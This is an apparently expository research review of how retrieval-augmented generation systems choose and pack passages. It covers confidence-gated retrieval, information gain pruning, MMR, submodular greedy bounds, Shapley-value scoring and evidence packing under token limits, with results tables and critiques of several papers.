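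Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, tested something close to the first half of this. Their generator answers from memory first, and the system retrieves passages only if the average log probability of that answer is low. This confidence test raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points over the best policy that ignores confidence, such as retrieving a fixed number of passages for every question, when both were limited to an average of two passages per question. The experiment used Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA questions and searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. So checking the generator's confidence in its answer from memory can produce a sizeable gain without scoring any passages.

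The gain from the confidence test depends on how often passages turn correct answers into wrong ones. Adding five Wikipedia passages corrected 9.2% of Qwen3-32B's TriviaQA answers but spoiled 15.8%, so accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.6%. When Dong and colleagues instead drew passages from small pools that usually contained the answer, retrieval rarely did harm, and the test's advantage almost disappeared at limits of one passage or more.

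Chen and colleagues found much the same with better retrieval. Three passages from an embedding search raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 from 0.250 to 0.440 on NQ and from 0.186 to 0.361 on SQuAD. Their full system also skips retrieval when the closed-book answer has low uncertainty, but removing this rule left average F1 over five datasets at 0.481. For the 72-billion-parameter version, removing it changed average F1 by only 0.003. The large gains from pruning in the BM25 experiments may therefore depend heavily on weak search results.

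The prompt may have made those results look worse. A generator told to use only the documents is supposed to ignore its own knowledge even when the passage is poor, but it can use that knowledge when the context is empty. BM25 passages don't always do this much harm. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025), which also used BM25, always retrieving instead of never retrieving raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 44.6% to 49.6% on NQ and from 17.6% to 31.2% on SQuAD, but lowered it from 63.6% to 61.0% on TriviaQA.

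The missing control also affects how another result should be read. Song and colleagues report that, with one BM25 passage on NQ, Qwen2.5-1.5B with pruning beat the 7-billion-parameter version without pruning, and they present pruning as an alternative to using a larger model. But the larger model scored only 0.149 in that setting, far below its closed-book score in the other study. A fairer comparison would be with the larger model given no passage, which would also have a shorter prompt.

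They also suggest that a deployed system return to relevance ranking or turn pruning off for a question when too few candidates pass the threshold. But this would put passages back into the prompts where removing them had helped.

### Does NDCG predict F1?

Song and colleagues also argue that better relevance rankings do not reliably produce better answers. They compared the average NDCG and F1 of seven methods on 2,724 NQ questions that have both relevance labels and reference answers. Each method started with the same five BM25 candidates.

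| Method | NDCG@1 | F1, M = 1 | NDCG@5 | F1, M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| Yes/no prompt | 0.054 | 0.191 | 0.083 | 0.231 |
| Query likelihood | 0.059 | 0.190 | 0.085 | 0.233 |
| BGE embeddings | 0.090 | 0.217 | 0.100 | 0.231 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Gain, threshold 0 | 0.072 | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.254 |
| Gain, threshold 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

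Across the seven methods, the Spearman correlation between NDCG and F1 is 0.11 with one slot and −0.54 with five. The method with the best answers has the lowest NDCG in both cases, which looks like strong evidence against choosing passages by relevance.

The two pruned methods account for most of this. Without them, the correlation for one slot is 0.90. The cross-encoder and BGE put more relevant passages first than BM25 did, and the answers improved accordingly. With five slots, the five unpruned methods give the generator the same five passages in different orders. Their F1 scores lie between 0.2295 and 0.2329, so the methods' ranking could easily be due to chance. The five-slot test can show that reordering has little effect, but not whether selecting more relevant passages would help.

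NDCG also gives an empty context a score of zero, even when the generator didn't need a passage. On the full NQ test set, about 28% of the questions had a passage above the 0.05 threshold. If the share was similar here, the average NDCG@1 on the questions that got a passage was about 0.15, well above the cross-encoder's 0.092 over all questions. The pruned method's low score therefore comes from its empty slots and doesn't show that it preferred less relevant passages.

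The labels seem sparse. If they are binary, an NDCG@1 of 0.092 means that the cross-encoder put a relevant passage first for only about 9% of the questions, yet average F1 was 0.221. Many good answers must have come from unlabeled passages or from the generator's memory.

Trappolini and colleagues' correlations, which averaged 0.54 for NDCG, are better evidence about relevance because all their contexts had five passages. Another contrary result comes from *CAR* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Less Is More for RAG* by some of the same researchers. Across several ranking methods, it found a correlation of 0.93 between the improvement in the ranking and the improvement in the answers.

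CAR applies the same idea more cautiously. It samples several answers without a passage and several with each candidate, then measures how closely the answers agree in meaning, so it works even when the generator's token probabilities are unavailable. If the answers without a passage already agree well enough, it leaves the ranking alone. Otherwise it moves passages that clearly increase agreement to the top and those that clearly reduce it to the bottom, keeping the original order within each group and dropping none. On NQ questions it improved F1 by an average of only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. This small gain is consistent with the earlier finding that reordering by confidence does little without pruning, although the two tests differ.

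### Confidence and correctness

A drop in uncertainty is a useful sign only if it is larger for passages that lead to correct answers. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured how uncertainty changed when a generator received passages, and grouped the questions by what happened to the answer. The table gives their results for Llama-2-chat 7B on PopQA with BM25. Their measure, predictive entropy, is the average negative log probability of ten sampled answers. It differs from the measure in information gain pruning, but it is also lower when the generator is more certain.

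| Answer without passages → with passages | Uncertainty without | Uncertainty with | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1.375 | 0.347 | 1.03 |
| Right → the same right answer | 0.735 | 0.419 | 0.32 |
| Wrong → the same wrong answer | 1.068 | 0.746 | 0.32 |
| Right → wrong | 0.933 | 0.636 | 0.30 |

Uncertainty fell by far the most when the passages corrected the answer, so the drop is informative about usefulness. But uncertainty also fell when the passages spoiled a correct answer, by about as much as when they changed nothing. The drops in the last two rows were not statistically significant for this measure, although they were for another that groups sampled answers by meaning. If the generators in the pruning experiments behave similarly, this could explain why a threshold above 0 works better than 0. A small drop can occur with any outcome, while a large one more often means that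 the passage supplied a missing answer.

Even irrelevant text can make a generator more certain. In the same study, Soudani and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant document reduced Llama-2-chat's average uncertainty from 1.29 to 1.11 and Mistral-7B's from 1.51 to 0.94, without improving the answers. Both models are old, and they did not test whether newer ones are less susceptible.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading but confident passage can score highly. A false passage that states one clear answer makes the next tokens easy to predict, just as a true one does. An accurate passage that mentions exceptions or competing accounts may spread the probability across more tokens. They tested the method only on Wikipedia, which probably contains fewer such falsehoods than the open web. As safeguards, they suggest restricting the sources, checking whether the selected passages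 agree, and verifying the final answer.

Experiments with deliberately false passages suggest that the danger is real, though they measured the confidence the models stated in words, not their token probabilities. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two 8-billion-parameter models a correct passage alone or together with two passages supporting a wrong answer. The models stated about the same confidence in both cases, but with the false passages it predicted much less reliably whether the answer was right. Adding two irrelevant or merely related passages instead raised the stated confidence. In ordinary retrieval with BM25, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence on NQ differed from its accuracy by 47 percentage points on average, although a correct answer still had higher confidence than an incorrect one about three quarters of the time.

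Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, rated the wording of wrong answers from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). The test used 100 questions, many of them about common misconceptions, and counted only those that the model could answer correctly from memory. For GPT-4o, wrong answers were rated on average 1.17 points higher when one of the three passages was false than when the passages were retrieved to be accurate, and 1.61 points higher when all three were false. Since the scale ends at 2, the wrong answers given with accurate passages were mostly hedged, while those based on false passages were mostly assertive. The sample is small and the ratings were done by hand, but a selector that rewards confidence would favour the passages that produced the assertive errors.

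### Passages scored one at a time

Information gain pruning compares each passage with an empty context, so, like single-passage utility, it doesn't account for redundancy or complementarity between passages. Near copies of a good passage all pass the threshold, which can waste part of the context budget when the method keeps several passages for a question.

The threshold can be worse than ranking alone for complementary passages. A ranking would still include the river passage from the clock example if there were room, but pruning would probably remove it before the system could combine it with the passage that names the town. None of the five datasets consists mainly of multi-hop questions, so the results don't show how often this happens. Song and colleagues propose measuring each passage's gain given the passages already selected, but did not test this.

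## Choosing passages as a set

Information gain pruning and relevance ranking can select duplicates even with better estimates, because both methods score each passage independently of the rest of the context. Two copies of a passage always get the same score, so a system that selects one usually selects the other too.

Facts that depend on each other cause a different problem. One passage might give a drug's code name, and another the side effects recorded under that code name. For someone asking about the drug's side effects, the first passage helps only if the second is also in the context, so no fixed score for it is right in every case. The system needs to score the whole set, or at least update each candidate's score as the set grows.

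### Maximal marginal relevance

A simple and still widely used method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed for search results and summaries. It builds the set S one passage at a time, always adding the candidate d with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(d, q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\text{sim}(d, s)$$

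The first term is the candidate's similarity to the question q. The second is its similarity to the closest passage already in S, which is zero while S is empty. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. MMR ranks passages by relevance alone when λ is 1, and only by how much they differ from those already chosen when λ is 0.

The table runs MMR on three invented passages with λ = 0.7. Passages 1 and 2 are near copies.

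| Passage | Similarity to the question | Similarity to passage 1 | Score in round one | Score in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | | 0.630 | (already chosen) |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.616 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0.400 |

In round two, passage 2 scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.331, so passage 3 overtakes it. If λ is above about 0.78, passage 2, the near copy, wins instead. If λ is 0.3, passage 3 scores 0. An off-topic passage with a similarity of 0.20 to the question and 0.05 to passage 1 would then beat it with a score of 0.025, only because it is so unlike passage 1.

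The first tests of MMR were small. In a pilot study, four of five undergraduates chose it over relevance ranking for a search task. When Carbonell and Goldstein used MMR to pick sentences from single articles, the precision of the selected sentences did not differ significantly between λ = 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The benefit was clearest when MMR was used to summarize several news stories together, since such stories tend to repeat the same background. Carbonell and Goldstein still considered plain relevance ranking appropriate when few documents are relevant.

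MMR also treats similar wording as repeated information, which is often wrong. A company's annual reports for two consecutive years may have nearly the same text but different figures. Answering a question about how profits changed requires both reports, but once MMR has selected one, it penalises the other.

### Diminishing returns and greedy selection

MMR never checks whether a different combination of passages would have been better overall. That check requires a score f(S) for the whole set S. Two properties of f help determine whether adding one passage at a time comes close to the best possible set.

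A score is monotone if adding passages never lowers it: f(S) ≤ f(T) whenever T contains everything in S. It is submodular if returns diminish, so that a passage adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains the small one:

$$f(S \cup \{d\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{d\}) - f(T) \qquad \text{for } S \subseteq T,\; d \notin T$$

Coverage scores have both properties. Suppose the system lists the facts an answer should include, gives each a weight, and lets f(S) be the total weight of the facts that appear in S. A passage adds only the facts that S lacks, so a second copy of a passage adds nothing, and a larger set lacks fewer facts.

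Rishi, Dwivedi and Kurmi (2026), in *Query-Aware Token Budgeting for Efficient Late-Interaction Visual Document Retrieval*, used a softer kind of coverage to search scanned pages. Their model stores about 350 vectors per page, and the system keeps only about 45 of them when it reranks the page. The score of a set of vectors is

$$f(S) = \sum_{i} \max_{d \in S} \text{sim}(q_i, d)$$

where q_i is the i-th token of the question and negative similarities count as zero. A new vector raises a question token's term only if it matches that token better than every vector already kept. The more vectors the set has, the harder that is, so returns diminish.

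Keeping the vectors with the highest individual similarities preserved 93.9% of the ranking quality (NDCG@5) that the model reached with all the vectors. Adding the same number of vectors one by one, according to their gain in coverage, preserved 98.4%. The first search and the budget were identical, so only the selection method differed. However, the experiment selected parts of pages rather than passages, and measured search quality rather than answer quality. The straightforward version of the better method also took about 34 times as long at the selection step.

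The step-by-step method is called greedy selection. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if f is monotone and submodular and the empty set scores zero, greedy selection with a limit of M items reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

To prove the bound, let O be the best set of M passages and S the set greedy selection has built so far. Because f is monotone, adding all of O to S would raise the score by at least f(O) − f(S). Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each member of O to S on its own sum to at least that much, so at least one member brings a gain of (f(O) − f(S))/M or more. Greedy selection takes the largest gain available, so each step closes at least 1/M of the gap between f(S) and f(O). After M steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/M)^M f(O), which is less than f(O)/e. For five passages, (4/5)⁵ is 0.328, so greedy selection reaches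 at least 67% of the best score.

No polynomial-time method that can only look up values of f guarantees a better ratio in general, as Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai (2021) note in *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy*. Greedy selection also needs relatively few evaluations of f. Choosing five passages from 100 candidates takes 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 = 490 evaluations, compared with about 75 million for checking every set. That is very little work if f is a formula over stored similarities, but far too much if each evaluation requires the generator to write an answer.

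### Passages of different lengths

Ranking candidates by gain per token is the natural change under a token limit, but it can fail badly. Suppose the budget is 160 tokens and the candidates are a 20-token passage worth 0.10 and a 160-token passage worth 0.60. The system takes the short passage first because it offers 0.005 per token, compared with 0.00375 for the long one. The long passage no longer fits in the remaining 140 tokens, so the total is 0.10 instead of 0.60. If the short passage were instead a one-token snippet worth 0.004, the system would still take it first and end up with less than 1% of the best score.

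Ranking by total gain avoids this mistake but makes the opposite one. If the alternative to the long passage were eight 20-token passages, each containing a different fact worth 0.10, ranking by total gain would still choose the long passage, worth 0.60, over the eight short ones, worth 0.80 together.

The usual fix is to run the gain-per-token method, compare its selection with the most valuable single passage that fits, and keep whichever scores higher. In the first example, this recovers the 0.60. Researchers took decades to establish the combined method's worst-case guarantee. Two early papers, one of them on document summarization, stated a guarantee of 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, but both proofs had errors. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) corrected the argument and proved a guarantee of 40.5%. Later work raised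 it to 42.7%, and Kulik and colleagues showed that it could not exceed 42.945%.

*Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β\*≈0.42944* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) settled the question with a partly computer-assisted proof. In its worst case, the best set consists of two long passages, each using about 46% of the budget, and one short passage. Many tiny snippets each repeat a little of these passages' content at a slightly better value per token. Greedy selection picks snippets until neither long passage fits, so it misses the rest of the long passages' content.

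Small implementation details affect the guarantee. If the best candidate doesn't fit, the program should skip it and try the next one, because a program that stops at that point guarantees only 35.8%. Testing the best single addition to the greedy selection at each stage raises the guarantee to 50%.

The worst case matters less when passages are short relative to the budget. Baliga and colleagues point out that if no passage takes more than a share δ of the budget, gain-per-token selection guarantees 1 − e^−(1−δ) of the best score even without the single-passage check. If each passage takes at most a tenth of the budget, as is roughly true of a 12,000-token prompt with 10 to 15 passages, the guarantee is 59%. It can fall to the worst-case figure only if a passage takes up at least about 44% of the budget.

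*A note on maximizing a submodular set function* (Sviridenko, 2004) also recovers the full 63% under a token limit, using partial enumeration. The program tries every possible starting set of up to three passages, completes each by gain per token, and keeps the best result. With 100 candidates, there are 166,751 starting sets, and the number of evaluations grows with the fifth power of the number of candidates. Kulik and colleagues proved that starting sets of up to two passages are enough, which reduces the count to 5,051 and the growth to the fourth power.

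### Where the guarantees stop

All of these results require diminishing returns, and linked facts violate that condition. Suppose the passage with the drug's code name and the passage with the side effects are each worth 0 alone, but the pair is worth 0.50. The second passage adds nothing to an empty set but adds 0.50 to a set that contains the first, so its return increases. Greedy selection starts with an empty set, where neither passage adds any value, so it stops without choosing anything.

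If a third passage is worth 0.05 alone and the context has room for two, greedy selection takes it first. Neither linked passage then adds anything by itself, so the system ends with 0.05 when the linked pair would have given 0.50. As the third passage's value approaches zero, so does the fraction of the best possible value that greedy selection achieves, which rules out any general guarantee. Greedy selection found the best pair in the clock example only because the company history was useful on its own.

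Partial enumeration would find the linked pair because it tries every pair as a starting set, which means 4,950 pairs for 100 candidates. To find a chain of three facts that are useful only together, it would have to try all 161,700 triples, and searching for longer chains soon becomes impractical.

V can also violate monotonicity, since adding a distractor lowers V(S). A system can avoid both difficulties by maximising a coverage score instead of V, but then the guarantee applies only to coverage and doesn't show that coverage is the right score to maximise. A set with 63% of the best possible coverage doesn't necessarily give the generator 63% of its best possible chance of answering correctly.

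### AdaGReS and its adaptive weight

*AdaGReS* is a recent attempt to bring this theory to RAG. Its score for a set adds up each passage's similarity to the question and subtracts the similarity between every pair of passages:

$$F(S) = \sum_{d \in S}\text{sim}(q,d) \;-\; \beta \sum_{\{d,d'\} \subseteq S}\text{sim}(d,d')$$

The full formula also has a weight on the first sum, set to 1 here. MMR penalises a candidate only for its closest match in the set, while this penalty counts every passage already chosen, so it grows as the set grows. A value of β that works for three passages may therefore be far too high for 30.

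The method therefore calculates β separately for each question. It divides the token budget by the average passage length to estimate how many passages will fit, k. It then looks for the β at which a typical candidate brings no further gain once k − 1 passages are in the set. If r is the average similarity to the question and ρ the average similarity between two candidates, this condition gives

$$\beta = \frac{r}{(k-1)\,\rho}$$

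With a budget of 1,500 tokens, passages of 150 tokens, r = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4, k is 10 and β is about 0.17. A typical passage's gain then falls steadily from 0.6 for the first passage to zero for the tenth, which is the last that fits in the budget.

The formula printed in the paper has (k − 1)/2 in place of k − 1, which doubles β. This larger β makes the total score of k typical passages zero, which is not the condition used in the derivation. In the example, β would be 0.33 and selection would stop after about five passages, leaving half of the budget unused. Anyone implementing the method has to choose between the two versions.

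In its guarantee, the paper also wrongly describes F as "approximately submodular", meaning that a passage's gain may increase as the set grows, but by no more than a small amount ε. F is exactly submodular as long as similarities can't be negative, which the paper assumes when it defines the score. Each additional passage can then only increase the penalty on the next one. In one place, the paper reaches the opposite conclusion because of a sign error.

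F is not monotone. Adding a candidate lowers the score once the penalty exceeds the candidate's relevance, and the adaptive weight is designed to bring the selection to exactly that point. The standard 63% result therefore doesn't apply. That result also assumes a limit on the number of passages, whereas AdaGReS limits the number of tokens and ranks candidates by total gain instead of gain per token.

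Even if the stated bound is correct, it is weak. It is 63% of the best score, minus kε/e, where ε is β times k times the highest similarity between any two candidates. If every pair in the example has a similarity of 0.4, the best score is 3.0 and 63% of it is 1.9, but the subtracted term is about 2.5, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Near-duplicates among the candidates, which the method is meant to handle, would raise the highest similarity and make the bound even weaker.

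The experiments are more encouraging but limited. On NQ and a collection of drug documents, AdaGReS's selections overlapped more with the gold passages than the same number of passages ranked by similarity. The improvement on the drug documents was small, even though that collection is highly repetitive. The paper attributes this partly to the embedding model, which did not reliably distinguish repetitive passages from complementary passages on the same subject. The experiments did not include MMR, so they don't show whether the adaptive weight improves on a simple diversity penalty. The paper compares the resulting answers only qualitatively and prints one example, about a car's airflow sensor.

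### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Another approach starts with all the candidates and measures how much each contributes. The simplest measure, leave-one-out, is the value of the full set C minus its value without passage d.

$$\text{LOO}(d) = V(C) - V(C \setminus \{d\})$$

This takes one evaluation per passage plus one for the full set. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that fewer evaluations can suffice if the model's output changes smoothly enough as parts of the prompt fade out. The number of evaluations then depends on the required accuracy, not the prompt's length. The method requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on a small retrieval task with a 1-billion-parameter model.

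Leave-one-out fails on duplicates. If two passages contain the same evidence, removing either one doesn't change the value because the other is still there, so both score zero. A system that drops every passage with a zero score would drop both and lose the evidence.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by averaging over smaller sets. Imagine adding the n candidates to an empty context in random order and recording how much each one adds when its turn comes. A passage's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

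$$\phi(d) = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{d\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\;\Delta(d \mid S)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in S come before d. The table compares three measures for an invented set of candidates whose values add up across the rows.

| Passages | Single-passage utility | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, worth 0.30 alone or together | 0.30 each | 0 each | 0.15 each |
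| Two linked facts, worth 0 apart and 0.50 together | 0 each | 0.50 each | 0.25 each |
| One independent passage worth 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total (the full set is worth 1.00) | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

Single-passage utility counts the copies twice and misses the linked facts, while leave-one-out does the reverse. The Shapley values divide each pair's worth equally and add up to the value of the full set. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) explains that they are the only way of assigning credit that satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable passages get equal scores, a passage that never changes the value gets zero, and if the value is the sum of two measures, each passage's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

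An exact calculation is impractical without shortcuts because it requires evaluating every subset of passages. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets, and 20 have more than a million. Sampling random orders requires fewer evaluations, but 50 orders of 20 passages still take about 1,000.

Patel and colleagues found a way to calculate exact Shapley values by sorting ratings, for one way of valuing a set of sources. A language model breaks the finished answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set is the sum, over the key points, of the highest rating among its sources. On questions from the multi-hop dataset MuSiQue, each with six candidate sources, the method's top sources agreed closely with human labels, and it used 5.4% of the tokens that the full calculation needed. However, the method can only run after the generator has answered, because it is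 designed to divide payment among publishers. And because only the highest rating for each point counts, the value can't represent two sources that support a point only in combination.

Ranking passages by Shapley value can miss the best set, even though the values divide credit fairly. Suppose the two copies in the table are worth 0.60 instead of 0.30, and the only other candidate is the independent passage. Each copy gets a Shapley value of 0.30 and the independent passage gets 0.20, so a system with room for two selects both copies. That set is worth 0.60, while one copy and the independent passage would be worth 0.80. With four copies, each gets only 0.15, so a system with room for one passage selects the independent one, worth 0.20, instead of a copy worth 0.60. The scores depend on all the candidates, including those the system will discard, and they don't change as it selects passages.

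### Shapley values as a pruning score

*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes the calculation practical by replacing the generator with a small network of 3 million parameters, which estimates the value of any set of sentences from their embeddings. For each question, the system samples 50 random orders of the sentences, averages the value each sentence adds, and keeps the sentences with the highest averages. The training labels record only which sentences humans marked as evidence, so the scores are Shapley values of a learned measure of relevance and don't measure what a sentence contributes to a generator's answer.

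The table gives the token F1 of GPT-5.4 when each method kept about half of the context. Provence is a larger model trained to remove irrelevant sentences.

| Context | HotpotQA | 2WikiQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.870 | 0.662 |
| Half, by BM25 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.482 |
| Half, by Provence | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.590 |
| Half, by Shapley value | 0.830 | 0.864 | 0.585 |

On the first two datasets, the Shapley method lost little answer quality compared with the full context and did better than the other pruners. On MuSiQue, every method lost a lot. The Shapley method's MuSiQue figure comes from a version of the network trained on MS MARCO. Versions trained on MuSiQue itself ranked the labelled evidence very accurately but gave worse answers, with F1 between 0.496 and 0.565. The dataset labels whole paragraphs, so the network had learned to keep filler sentences from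 the right paragraphs. Chen and colleagues ran each test of answer quality only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

These results don't show that the Shapley calculation itself was responsible. When Chen and colleagues kept the same network and replaced Shapley values with leave-one-out, leave-one-out did about as well. On HotpotQA, a sentence with evidence ranked above one without it 78.4% of the time with Shapley values and 77.9% with leave-one-out, which took less than half as long. In a test that hid five facts in a long text, all five survived pruning in an average of 68.5% of cases with leave-one-out and 65.5% with Shapley values from 50 random orders. Shapley values needed about 500 orders to match leave-one-out. Noise from random sampling seems to have cancelled out the theoretical advantage of Shapley values on these benchmarks, which may contain few duplicates.

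Chen and colleagues also tried a version of the network with a mathematical constraint meant to favour increasing returns, as when linked facts are more useful together than separately. This version ranked evidence slightly better on HotpotQA but slightly worse on MuSiQue, although both consist of multi-hop questions. It did much worse on MS MARCO.

The case for Shapley values therefore rests mainly on an example that Chen and colleagues constructed. The question asks for the current standard dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Of the ten sentences, two give the new dose of 8 mg, two name the medical officer who issued it, and one cancels the old dose. Leave-one-out gives the four duplicated sentences scores between −0.1 and 0.1, so it can't separate them from the irrelevant sentences. Their Shapley values are between 0.5 and 0.8, well above those of the irrelevant sentences.

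But the same example shows the weakness of any fixed ranking. The three highest Shapley values belong to the sentence cancelling the old dose and the two sentences giving the new one. A system with room for three sentences would include the new dose twice and leave out the officer's name. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but the network could instead estimate what each sentence adds to those already kept, which might lower the score of the repeated dose and make room for the name.

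## Packing evidence into a tight token limit

Scoring passages as a set should matter most when very little text fits. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala tests such a score with a budget of 160 tokens, about the length of one Wikipedia passage in the pruning experiments. The main test uses HotpotQA, where each question needs evidence from two documents, so the system has to cut the documents into snippets and pack a few of them. Choosing the snippets as a set gave better answers than adding them in order of relevance until the budget ran out. But it rarely did better than a simple hand-tuned rule, and it didn't clearly help when the search had missed much of the evidence.

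### Does the answer survive?

Recall does not detect answers lost in packing, so Bala uses a measure called answer-in-context. It is 1 if an accepted answer appears as an unbroken string in the text the generator receives, and 0 if not.

In 7,739 cases (each case is one question packed by one method), the first five results included all the gold documents. Packing still lost the answer in 27% of these cases. Exact match was 0.50 when packing kept the answer and 0.11 when it did not. The 27% somewhat overstates the loss, because some contexts give the answer in different words. HotpotQA also includes yes/no questions, such as whether two people had the same nationality, and both biographies can reach the generator without containing the word "yes".

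Answer-in-context predicts the quality of the answers better than measures based on gold documents do:

| Measure | Correlation with F1 on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| Answer-in-context | 0.50 |
| Share of gold documents with a snippet in the context | 0.33 |
| Recall@5 | 0.31 |
| Share of the context that comes from gold documents | 0.26 |

Answer-in-context accounts for variation in F1 that recall does not. On HotpotQA, recall alone accounts for 8.5% of the variation (R² = 0.085), and the two measures together account for 25.7%. Adding answer-in-context raised R² by 0.23 on MuSiQue and by 0.27 on 2WikiQA.

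Having the answer in the context is clearly not the same as answering correctly, although the link between them could be called close to a tautology, since a generator that copies its answers from the context can be right only if the answer is there. Half of the answers were not exact matches even though the right string was in the context, and 11% were correct without it, presumably from memory or by guessing. Bala also argues that answer-in-context differs from recall, and the correlation of 0.41 between them supports this. The added R² is less impressive than it looks, though, because computing answer-in-context requires the correct answer, which gives it a built-in advantage over a measure that doesn't use it. For the same reason, answer-in-context can be used to evaluate a packing method but not to choose snippets for a new question.

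Long answers rarely appear word for word in any source, so Bala uses a graded version of the measure for them, the largest share of the answer's words that occur close together in the context. On ExpertQA, a set of questions with long answers, the strict measure was 0 for every question, while the graded version had a correlation of 0.32 with F1.

### A packing score with four parts

Since the packer doesn't know the answer, it looks for the set of snippets S with the highest value of

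$$F(S) = \text{Rel}(S) + 0.5\,\text{Query}(S) + 0.4\,\text{Rep}(S) + 0.3\,\text{Div}(S)$$

| Part | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Relevance (Rel) | Snippets whose words match the question |
| Question coverage (Query) | Question words that no chosen snippet contains yet |
| Representation (Rep) | Similarity between the chosen snippets and all the candidates, up to a cap |
| Source diversity (Div) | Relevant snippets from different documents |

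Representation is a sum over every candidate i in the full set C:

$$\text{Rep}(S) = \sum_{i \in C} \min\Big(\sum_{j \in S}\text{sim}(i,j),\; 0.3\sum_{j \in C}\text{sim}(i,j)\Big)$$

Once the chosen snippets reach the cap for a candidate, adding more text similar to that candidate doesn't raise its score. The source diversity score takes the square root of the total relevance of the snippets chosen from each document, then sums these roots. Two snippets with a relevance of 1 each therefore add 1.41 if they come from the same document and 2 if they come from different ones. The system then rescales each part of the score to between 0 and 1.

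All four parts of F have diminishing returns, so the packer can select snippets greedily by gain per token, then check the result against the best single snippet. The packer accounts for the rest of the set, but it doesn't measure marginal utility, because nothing in F depends on what the generator knows or how it answers. No part of F can fall when the set grows, so the packer has no way to leave out a distractor that fits.

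Bala compared it with several other ways to use the same candidates. One is a hand-tuned rule that prefers snippets that add new question words and come from new documents. These preferences roughly cover two of the four parts, but the rule ignores length when it ranks snippets. Another is LLMLingua-2, a prompt compressor that deletes individual words. The generator was Qwen2.5-3B, and the figures are averages over three runs of 500 HotpotQA questions.

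| Method | F1 | Exact match | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.326 | 0.233 | 130 |
| Filling by relevance | 0.400 | 0.306 | 151 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | 0.410 | 0.313 | 152 |
| Hand-tuned rule | 0.429 | 0.331 | 152 |
| Four-part packer | 0.451 | 0.359 | 146 |
| Best method for each question (oracle) | 0.601 | 0.487 | 142 |

The packer gained 0.051 over filling by relevance and used slightly fewer tokens. Penalising similarity alone, as maximal marginal relevance does, gained only 0.010. The oracle's large lead is partly luck, because it picks the best of several results after the fact. Relevance here means matching words. Bala did not test filling the budget with a modern reranker's top snippets, which would be a harder baseline to beat.

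### Where the packer helps

The packer's lead over the hand-tuned rule was not consistent. Bala compared them 14 times across datasets, budgets and generators, and found no significant difference in 12 comparisons. One favoured the packer (HotpotQA at 160 tokens with the 3B generator) and one favoured the rule (the same test with a 14B generator). Bala acknowledges that one positive result is about what chance would produce in that many tests. The packer's lead over filling by relevance was more reliable. The table gives differences in F1 at 160 tokens.

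| Dataset and generator | Packer minus filling by relevance | Packer minus hand-tuned rule |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | +0.051 | +0.022 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.054 | −0.010 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B | +0.044 | −0.029 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| HotpotQA, Falcon3-3B | +0.029 | −0.004 |
| HotpotQA, Phi-3.5-mini | +0.048 | +0.002 |
| 2WikiQA, Qwen2.5-3B | +0.016 | −0.008 |
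| CovidQA, Qwen2.5-3B | +0.010 | −0.010 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-3B | −0.003 | +0.011 |

Every HotpotQA gain over filling by relevance is statistically significant, and so are the gains at budgets of 96, 128 and 224 tokens. The differences on the other three datasets in the table are not significant. On MuSiQue, the first five results included all the gold documents for only 18% of the questions, so the packer often could not complete the evidence. Retrieving 12 documents instead of five did not give the packer an advantage over the rule. On CovidQA, one passage usually answers the question and most of the retrieved text is relevant, so there is little to combine. Bala worked out these conditions after seeing the results, and no separate experiment has confirmed them.

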